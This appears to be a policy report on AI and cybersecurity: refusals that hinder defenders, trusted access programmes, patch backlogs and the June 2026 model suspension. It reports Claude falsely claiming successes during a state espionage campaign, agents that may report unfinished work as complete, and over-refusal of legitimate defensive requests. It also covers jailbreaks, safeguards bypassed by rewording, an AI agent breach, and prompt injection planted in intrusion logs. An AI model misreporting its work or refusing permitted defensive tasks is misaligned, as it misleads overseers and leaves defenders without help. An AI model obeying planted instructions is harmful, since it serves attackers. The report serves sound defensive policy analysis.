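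The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails by so much on exploits. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns only from the answers its developer can collect, and classifiers block many answers about exploits. If so, safeguards slow copying as well as direct misuse. GLM-5.2 fits this explanation less well, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. However, Z.ai may have acquired the hacking skills another way.

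A jailbreak or a stolen account gives an attacker immediate access to the current frontier model. Governments cannot rule out jailbreaks, but their testers have helped developers fix some. A company can fix a hosted model for every user at once and record each jailbreak attempt. The developer of GLM-5.3 can do neither for downloaded copies, and Anthropic found that it could bypass the model's safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

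### States with their own models

A foreign state that builds its own model can use it without anyone's permission. The United States can still restrict exports of advanced chips and make American weights harder to steal. R Street points out that China has kept advancing despite export controls, but this does not show whether, or how much, the controls slowed it. Public tests cover only the models that Chinese companies release, and an intelligence service might have a stronger one. A state may therefore be less far behind than its open-weight models suggest.

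Allies also have reason to build alternatives. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, designed its Fugu system to coordinate several models and work around export controls. The company says Fugu matches Fable and Mythos. R Street repeats this claim without citing an independent test.

### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. A group that the company calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of its operations in an espionage campaign, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic said that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few, mostly with common hacking tools. It also said that Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

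Claude was a frontier model at the time, but it mainly gave the group speed and labour. The campaign also took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which GLM-5.2 had matched on UK AISI's simulated network by June 2026. A similar group could probably now do the same work on its own machines, where no company would see it.

In one of the later cases in Joyce's testimony, criminals used an AI model to find a flaw that the software's maker did not know about and to write an exploit for it, known as a zero-day exploit. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google found it and helped the maker patch the flaw first. As of June 2026, Google had confirmed no other zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. Joyce infers that states have been researching the same methods, and so expects that others are already in use.

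She also described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits, and a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents to probe technology companies in Asia. She did not name the models in any of these cases. Overall, she judged that attackers do not need "unprecedented breakthrough model capabilities", because they have succeeded with less advanced models inside a harness, the software that directs a model's work.

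The breach of Hugging Face in July is strong evidence that frontier models can break into a real company. But no human attacker was behind it, so we can learn little from it about how criminals or states get such models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

None of these accounts describes a criminal or a state using a model that a government or developer had restricted. The restrictions may have worked, or attackers may have done well enough without those models. The known cases probably overstate the share of attackers who use hosted models. Anthropic could reconstruct what GTG-1002 did because the group worked through Anthropic's service, while someone running an open-weight model privately leaves no such record.

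### Do attackers press on regardless?

R Street argues that attackers will go on spying, extorting and stealing whether or not the United States slows public access to frontier models. It says that open-weight models already match Mythos at finding some flaws, and that tiered access therefore mainly hurts defenders who aren't given access. It adds that a bank with the same model as its attackers has the advantage, because only the bank can scan its own source code.

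R Street's main evidence for parity is a test by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair. Aisle showed eight open-weight models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Mythos's best-known finds, and all eight detected it. But recognising a flaw in the relevant code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and writing an exploit is harder still. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent. R Street's claim went well beyond the evidence available when it was made, around the time of the June suspension, but GLM-5.3's results since then have made it more credible.

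Supporters of restrictions reply that a few months are worth having if defenders use them. UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good reason to give hospitals a head start, but they may be too slow to get much done in four months.

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of CSET take a middle position in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). Like R Street, they think access controls can only be temporary. But they do not expect wider access to solve the problem, because someone still has to test patches and install them on fragile, understaffed systems. They want the government to lead the broader defensive effort and criticise it for cutting CISA's resources.

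Supporters of restrictions also point out that companies can monitor hosted models and close accounts. Anthropic's monitoring caught even a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, and the company closed its accounts, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. This protection lasts only as long as attackers prefer hosted models, and that preference should weaken as open-weight models improve.

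Restrictions could plausibly hold back less skilled attackers for longest. People who cannot build a harness or run a large model depend on products that others maintain, and may give up when a product blocks their request. But commercial services will run an open-weight model for anyone who pays, and a free, well-made harness would remove much of the remaining difficulty.

The evidence on this last group is also the thinnest. Aisle, CAISI and UK AISI all had experts set up their tests, so the results indicate what a skilled attacker could do. They support R Street's argument most strongly for organised criminals and states. GTG-1002 and APT45 were also state groups. To find out how much a restriction deters beginners, researchers would have to track what beginners do after a hosted model blocks them, including how many switch to an open-weight model.

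## What do refusals and access limits cost defenders?

Safeguards that may deter novice attackers also hinder network defenders. In the exposure-window formula, withholding a model from defenders delays D, the day they get it. A refusal lengthens R, the time repairs take, because defenders must reword the request, switch to another model or do the work by hand.

### Why a safeguard blocks defensive work

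Safeguards judge a request by its text, which may be the same whether users are checking their own code for flaws or code they have stolen. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives a series of requests that starts with scanning a private codebase for common security flaws. Answering this first request helps an attacker only a little. If the user also asks for an exploit for each flaw, a model that complies does the main technical work of an attack. If the user then asks it to find vulnerable machines and run the exploits on them, it does nearly all the work. The second request is the hardest to judge, because maintainers also need exploits.

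This example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when a developer makes a classifier stricter. Suppose a model gets 10,000 security requests a day, 100 from attackers and the rest from defenders. A lenient setting that blocks 60 per cent of attackers' requests and 2 per cent of defenders' stops 60 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. A stricter setting that blocks 90 per cent of attackers' requests and 10 per cent of defenders' stops 90 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones. For each extra harmful request it stops, the stricter setting also blocks about 26 more harmless ones.

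That could still be a good trade. Linder and colleagues point out that a few capable attackers cause much of the harm, while the benefit to defence builds up across many users. One of the 30 extra harmful requests might have led to ransomware in a hospital, while most of the false positives might delay someone by a minute. They propose rating each request on how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise the answer takes, how much it would help a defender and how often honest users make such requests. The ratings depend on expert judgement, and an attacker can get round them by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 did.

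Current models' refusals can also depend on how a request is worded, which protects nobody. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to search cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. All three refused when the request opened one way and complied when it opened another way, although the actions were identical. Security experts saw little defensive value in the task, so an attacker who reworded the request would have gained more than an honest user would.

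### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. The researchers, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 291 of the prompts.

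| Prompts | Refused (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 19.5 |
| To GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10.2 |
| To Llama-3.3-70B (Meta, open-weight) | 6.6 |
| With an attack term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5 |
| Without one | 11.2 |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8 |
| Not claiming it | 11.6 |
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings) | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
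| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0 |

Models refused prompts with attack terms at 2.72 times the rate of prompts without them. These rates fit the overall refusal rate only if the comparison group is all the remaining prompts, though Campbell and colleagues call that group "semantically equivalent". Differences between tasks may therefore explain part of the gap. The rates imply that about one prompt in twenty contained an attack term. Those prompts account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so defenders could not have prevented most refusals by avoiding the listed words.

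The researchers also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused and one accepted prompt, a predictor based on the meaning of the whole text identified the refused one 83 per cent of the time. A predictor based only on attack terms and claims of authorisation was right 57 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The models seem to react to how closely a request resembles an attack, and much defensive work resembles one.

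Students were refused nearly twice as often when they told a model that they were authorised, for example by mentioning the defending team. They may have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers had a model rewrite the prompts without the claim. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence that the claim itself increases refusals, but the published rates imply only about 130 such prompts, and so about ten fewer refusals. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 per cent for prompts with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

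Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust these claims because attackers often make them falsely. A model that refused less whenever someone claimed to be a defender would be easy to fool. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, while Linder and colleagues prefer that models ignore a user's stated purpose because they can't verify it. A developer could do both by checking customers outside the conversation, as trusted access programmes do.

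Whether a refusal counts as a mistake depends heavily on context, as one of the published prompts shows. A student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition. Llama refused, then complied after the rewrite. Campbell and colleagues can call the refusal a mistake because they know where the prompt came from, but a stranger could use the same tool to break into a network.

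Campbell and colleagues probably inflated some of the refusal rates by the way they counted. Their software looked for set phrases and counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. A good malware analysis might easily contain either phrase, so the 34.3 per cent refusal rate for that task is especially doubtful. In a sample of 200 answers, the software labelled half as refusals, while human readers labelled 35 per cent. The researchers therefore describe their rates as upper bounds.

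Developers have since replaced all three models, and the study measured refusals rather than breaches. Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have indicated whether refusals weakened teams' defenses, but they report no result. Refusals have continued since the 2024 models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes a recent lab exercise at the security firm ExtraHop, whose engineers asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw. Many models refused. Most completed a reworked version of the task, but one major model refused every version. A single exercise cannot establish how often this happens elsewhere.

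Refusals may become a bigger problem for defenders as they hand work to agents. A person can reword a refused question, but an agent may stop halfway or report an unfinished job as complete. If each step of a ten-step investigation had the study's 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, independently of the others, the agent would finish without a refusal only 27 per cent of the time.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

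After the July breach, Hugging Face's responders had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents. They first sent the records, which were full of attack commands and exploit code, to frontier models through commercial services, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). TechTarget identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran another model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model in-house kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

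Accounts differ on how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face's response and how much GLM-5.2 helped. *The safety penalty* (2026), from Cisco's threat research arm, Talos, claims that the switch delayed the response but does not specify how long the delay was. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company used the model to analyse the attack and contained it very quickly. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports and found no evidence of "any significant real-time defense" by open models. The article concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to work out afterwards what had happened.

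Hugging Face's disclosure mostly fits that reading. The company's own monitoring, which also used language models, had already detected the intrusion, so the refusals hindered only the investigation. That still matters, because responders who don't know which credentials an intruder took can't be sure they have changed the right ones.

In an opinion piece for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the consultant Brian Williamson argues much more broadly that AI defence matches AI attack as long as safeguards don't hinder it. He says governments should avoid hasty rules that could delay defenders' access to models. In his view, restrictions will at best delay determined attackers, so governments should embrace open models, including Chinese ones. He also worries about the EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves, because defenders might want to use chatbots to waste attackers' time.

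The incident best supports Williamson's case for open models, because an effective ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. It gives less support to his case against government rules, because private companies' safeguards blocked the requests and he does not show that any government rule caused them to. The defence also did not match the attack, since the agents had already taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, that defenders should have a capable, vetted model ready to run themselves, and said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

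### Time lost by security teams

SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of them used AI in their security work, up from half a year earlier, and 63 per cent saw significant shortcomings in how it detected or responded to threats. The main complaints were false alarms, missed new threats and confident but wrong answers. Two-thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said more than twenty times. These figures suggest that even a model that never refused would waste a good deal of defenders' time, though they do not measure the time lost to refusals.

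Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the extra work analysts do when a model refuses a request. It does not measure the penalty, but it urges security teams to track their own refusal rates. A refusal rate alone would be a poor measure of the time lost. If a team sends 200 requests a day and the model refuses 12 per cent of them, the team loses 24 minutes if rewording each one takes a minute, but 12 hours if each refusal means half an hour of manual work. Teams would also need to record what they did after each refusal and whether an intruder was active at the time.

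Defenders without access to one model may miss flaws that other models don't find. The security company Palo Alto Networks tested several models and found that none detected more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and that their findings overlapped surprisingly little, TechTarget reports. The results also suggest that defenders could make up part of the loss by combining several available models, if they can pay for them and have the staff to check the findings.

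### Do companies or governments cause the refusals?

Developers usually write a refusal policy themselves and train their models, or separate classifiers, to apply it, as Linder and colleagues describe. Executive Order 14409, SB 53 and the June suspension can't explain the refusals in Campbell and colleagues' study, because the models tested date from 2024, before any of these took place. All three models came from American companies under the same national law, yet Claude refused three times as often as Llama, most likely because the companies built and trained their models differently.

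Companies also started limiting access before the US government did. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners two months before the executive order. Even Z.ai, which is outside US jurisdiction, at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios.

Since June, however, the US government has given developers a strong reason to be stricter. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic responded with a stricter classifier. Officials also wanted the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol to last until OpenAI could offer assurances about its safeguards. A developer in this position could lose its main product over one publicised jailbreak, which would hurt it much more than frustrating a thousand analysts.

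Legal liability also encourages refusals. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act can penalise developers for neglecting serious risks, but neither fines them for refusing a hospital's harmless request. So far this pressure is probably weaker than the threat of suspension, since SB 53's fines are small and the European Commission could not impose any until August. Developers also worry about their reputations. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, said that AI companies expect "pushback" if they don't add safeguards and see them as necessary to stay in business. That pushback could come from customers as well as officials.

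The June order did not cover Claude Opus, but it too largely refused the responders' requests at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's policies would have blocked much of the work even without the order, because Anthropic may have tightened Opus to avoid a second one. Researchers could separate the two causes by sending the same defensive requests to several models before and after an official intervention. For now, the evidence suggests that companies cause most refusals and that government pressure has added an unknown number since June. When the government has a model withdrawn, it is directly responsible for defenders' loss of access.

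### Defenders with fewer limits

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, used the Hugging Face case to argue that the United States only becomes less competitive when its models are limited on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but his complaint matches what its responders experienced. Lighter government rules might not produce the models Sacks wants, because developers would still have their own reasons to make models refuse.

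Lighter limits on the model itself help both defenders and attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2 for security work, called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" experience. In the same article, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak the model for hacking.

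Many defenders would struggle to run their own model as a fallback for refused requests. Cisco Talos warns that the hardware can take months to obtain and that most security teams lack the specialists. Renting dedicated computing power avoids much of that work, but it is often scarce, and a shared service may reintroduce the provider's safeguards. A team can also use a frontier model for most tasks and send refused requests to a smaller model of its own, but it then has to maintain two systems. Cisco Talos also suggests that an industry could fund a shared model governed by its members, though they might all need it at once during an attack on the whole sector. A rural hospital is more likely to get a fallback model through a security supplier, and some suppliers now build products that switch models when one refuses.

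A model that refuses less can also add risks to an investigation. Attackers write some of the text in an intrusion log, so they can plant instructions there to mislead the model reading it. Agents built on a DeepSeek model resisted such instructions poorly in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2 may resist them better, but a security team should test that before an attack, while it still has time to choose another model.

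## Does early access for selected defenders get software repaired?

Under trusted access programmes, vetted defenders face fewer of these refusals, and some get a model months before the public. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, reported it to the software's maintainers, written a patch and installed it on the machines at risk.

### Who gets in and what they receive

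Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, who received Claude Mythos Preview to examine their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, in over 15 countries and in industries that the first group mostly didn't include, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looks for organisations whose code is so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements. For professionals outside Glasswing, a separate Cyber Verification Program lifts some safeguards on Anthropic's other models.

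OpenAI's scheme began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber. By April OpenAI was planning to extend it to thousands of verified people and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company now calls it Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for advanced security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber, but that customers can't use it to look for weak points in live systems. Individuals, companies and governments can apply, and OpenAI decides which security vendors may build products on its models.

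The government's role in these choices is unclear. Anthropic says it worked with the US government for several weeks before the June expansion, but doesn't say whether officials proposed or rejected anyone. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed the day of that expansion, gives officials a say in who gets early access to covered models.

### What the partners found

Press reports such as R&D World (2026) cited three results from Glasswing's first month, all of which appear in Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. The partners together found more than 10,000 flaws of that severity.

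Only the Firefox figure is a count of repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the other flaws its partners had patched, and it withheld details because publishing them early would put users at risk. Mozilla is also a favourable case because it controls the browser's code and can send updates straight to users. The best outside evidence that other partners made repairs is Mosk's finding, described earlier, that attackers exploited fewer of the flaws in their software.

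### From finding to patch in open-source software

Anthropic has published far more about open-source software, which it scans itself. It passes candidate flaws to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge how severe it is and write a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask to skip this review, and Anthropic sends them the findings directly. The table gives the 2 November counts from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

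| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown |

The first delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. The firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates and had reported fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that are real. An attacker with a similar model could find those flaws in the public code before the maintainers learn of them. Delay also wastes work, as Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*: maintainers had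 already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

The second delay is between report and patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, by 22 May. By November they had patched 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

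In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before the finder publishes, Anthropic could miss patches released without a public advisory, and maintainers were overloaded, with several asking it to report more slowly. The 90-day window now explains much less. Even if every patch so far had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. That figure is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and 1,129 of the early reports had gone out unreviewed.

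Some of the unpatched reports may not need a patch. The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, but that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of one set of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 per cent of the same set.

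Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl is one project and may be unusual, but each false report takes time that a maintainer would otherwise spend patching real flaws.

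Outsiders can't tell how many flaws have been patched. In November, Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the company's dashboard reported 629. About 4 per cent of reports therefore led to a patch by the ledger's count, and about 12 per cent by the dashboard's. Garrity says that fixes have stalled, because the ledger had gained only 15 since his September analysis. But the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, so his conclusion depends on which record is right. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic withholds a finding's details from the ledger until its disclosure period ends. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

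Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the dashboard's count for open-source software after seven months. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were, so many could be trivial. The customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, which suggests that for routine repairs, having staff and control of the code matters more than early access to the strongest model.

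### From patch to installed update

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix. It warns that users may not have installed the fix, but gives no installation figures. Aspen Digital (2026) provides the closest substitute, with figures for flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are already using. The median time to fully resolve one has risen from 32 days to 43, while the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation has fallen below a day. Organisations have more reason to hurry with flaws in this catalogue, so other flaws probably take longer than 43 days to resolve.

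Attackers can use a new patch to build an attack, as described earlier, and they are getting faster at it. In November Google reported at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

There are also far more patches to install. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, bringing the year's total so far to over 5,100. Microsoft attributes the volume to bug-hunting with language models. Administrators have to test these updates before installing them, because a faulty update, like an attack, can stop a hospital's records system. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI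 agents before its own engineers have finished testing them, so customers get fixes sooner but have to take on the testing themselves.

Administrators don't have to treat every patch as urgent. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide in 2026, only about 200 had entered CISA's list by mid-November, and Hackaday advises patching those first. A small hospital could manage that many. But CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it against somebody, so the list doesn't help the first victims.

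For open-source software, the longest measured delay is between the report and the patch. For products from large vendors, which now release thousands of patches, it is probably between the patch's release and its installation. Giving a model to more people who look for flaws doesn't shorten either delay unless they also help with the repairs. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and says it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

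### Who is left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing has only about 200 members. With so few places, it makes sense to choose organisations by how many people an attack on them would affect, because one supplier's patch can protect thousands of customers. But a patch won't fix a badly configured network at a small water company. The security requirements for membership may also exclude the organisations that most need help.

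OpenAI has made the largest offer to this group. In September it committed $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support over six months, with priority for defenders short of resources (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists essential services, governments, banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers among the priority recipients, and mentions a pilot in the water sector. The six months run until March 2027, so it is too early to expect results. Much of the offer is credits for OpenAI's own products, which a rural hospital can't use to pay a technician to install updates overnight.

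Open-source maintainers mostly encounter Glasswing by receiving its reports. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run on request, but they have to sort the results themselves, which shifts the reviewing from paid security firms to people who are often volunteers. Anthropic also said that month that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. Its November total for direct reports was lower, at 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had stopped counting duplicates of its own findings and some findings it had withdrawn. Because of the duplicates, some maintainers had probably read about the same flaw twice.

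Foreign defenders can also lose access through an American export decision, as Glasswing's partners did with Mythos 5 in June.

Vaibhav Garg of Comcast told the Broadband Breakfast panel that companies should not settle these questions alone. He called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", modelled on the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Researchers and software makers began to work out shared rules for disclosure in the 1990s. Today a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after a set period, under rules everyone knows in advance. A comparable process for access could publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and give reasons for rejections, whereas the US government keeps its own framework secret. The process would not need to name those it accepts, because a list would show attackers whose accounts to steal.

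### What the clearinghouse has done

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the executive order's deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as part of the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

In practice, Gold Eagle sorts vulnerability reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the new tool takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, checks them, removes duplicates and opens cases for those that meet CISA's standards. It opens these cases in VINCE, CISA's existing platform where researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

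This could save maintainers a lot of time. Anthropic's ledger alone contained 1,654 duplicates in November, and the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, say different researchers keep finding the same bugs after AI tools have identified them. But Gold Eagle is voluntary and cannot make anyone write a patch. In Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called it "a coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes". In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs called it "directionally right" but said coordination does not produce the engineers or scheduled downtime that repairs need.

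Gold Eagle also depends on companies to share what they find. Anthropic has said it will take part, but the administration has not named the participants, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Two industry schemes, Akrites and Athena, already do similar work with several of the same technology companies. Lawyers may also advise companies to be cautious about sharing. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted at the launch that the main legal protections for companies that share such information were authorised by Congress only until 30 September 2026.

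Public accounts of Gold Eagle describe its intended role but give no count of the reports it has handled or the patches that followed, so its effect on repairs is unknown. A monthly table like Anthropic's would reveal no secrets about individual flaws and would let outsiders judge whether the clearinghouse works.

CISA's capacity is just as hard to judge, though Ji and Lohn of CSET criticise cuts to the agency. Under the order, CISA is to help others get the strongest models, but that does not establish whether its own analysts have them or how many it has assigned to the task. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, told a security conference in August that defenders need "ruthless prioritization", according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

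CISA has done more to enforce that priority inside government. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Federal civilian agencies may have only three days to repair the worst flaws. On 26 October CISA gave them until 29 October to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, as MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports. So many products contain PHP that an agency may struggle to find every copy in that time. Krell says that agencies already miss CISA's mandatory deadlines, and the directive does not bind hospitals or private utilities.

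### Money for repair, or rules on release?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to pay for repairs where owners can't. Its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends funds for open-source projects, smaller businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities. It also recommends that CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, then hand the routine data collection to a new federally funded research centre. Aspen Digital warns that handing out models without people to check their findings produces only noise. It proposes that CISA publish a catalogue of useful models and harnesses, with worked examples, guidance on checking results and training for operators. A new council would work with local volunteer groups and university clinics to help distribute them.

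The two organisations disagree about restrictions. Aspen Digital thinks the government has put limits on models ahead of help for defenders, while CSIS supports both the 30-day review and the spending. CSIS is right that a government can do both. The review and the spending compete only for officials' time and for the few specialists who can do either job.

If a government had to choose, paying for repairs would probably protect more of the defenders outside the access programmes. Each day cut from the repair time, R, shortens an open exposure window by a day without delaying anyone's access. If a contractor cut a utility's installation time from 43 days to 20, the utility would gain 23 days on every urgent flaw, including those that attackers find with a foreign open-weight model beyond the scope of American rules. Holding back a model's release would gain the utility time only against attackers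 who would have used that model.

This judgement is based on where the delays are, because nobody appears to have compared the two policies directly. Funding also takes time to have an effect, because an agency needs months to hire people, a volunteer may not want a second job, and a hospital can't switch off its scanners for every update. A short hold on an unusually dangerous model could still be useful while that work begins.

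How the money is spent matters as much as the amount. CSIS also wants Congress to require or encourage a thorough search for weaknesses across government and civilian networks. Without more people to write, test and install patches, such a search would mainly add to the thousands of reports that maintainers haven't dealt with.

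## What happened when the US government suspended two models in June 2026?

Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for three days before a government order ended their access. Anthropic had released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026 together with Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with stricter safeguards. By Friday night, no customer could use either model.

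| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Anyone, with a stricter classifier | The approved organisations, with access for others under discussion |

### From release to shutdown and back

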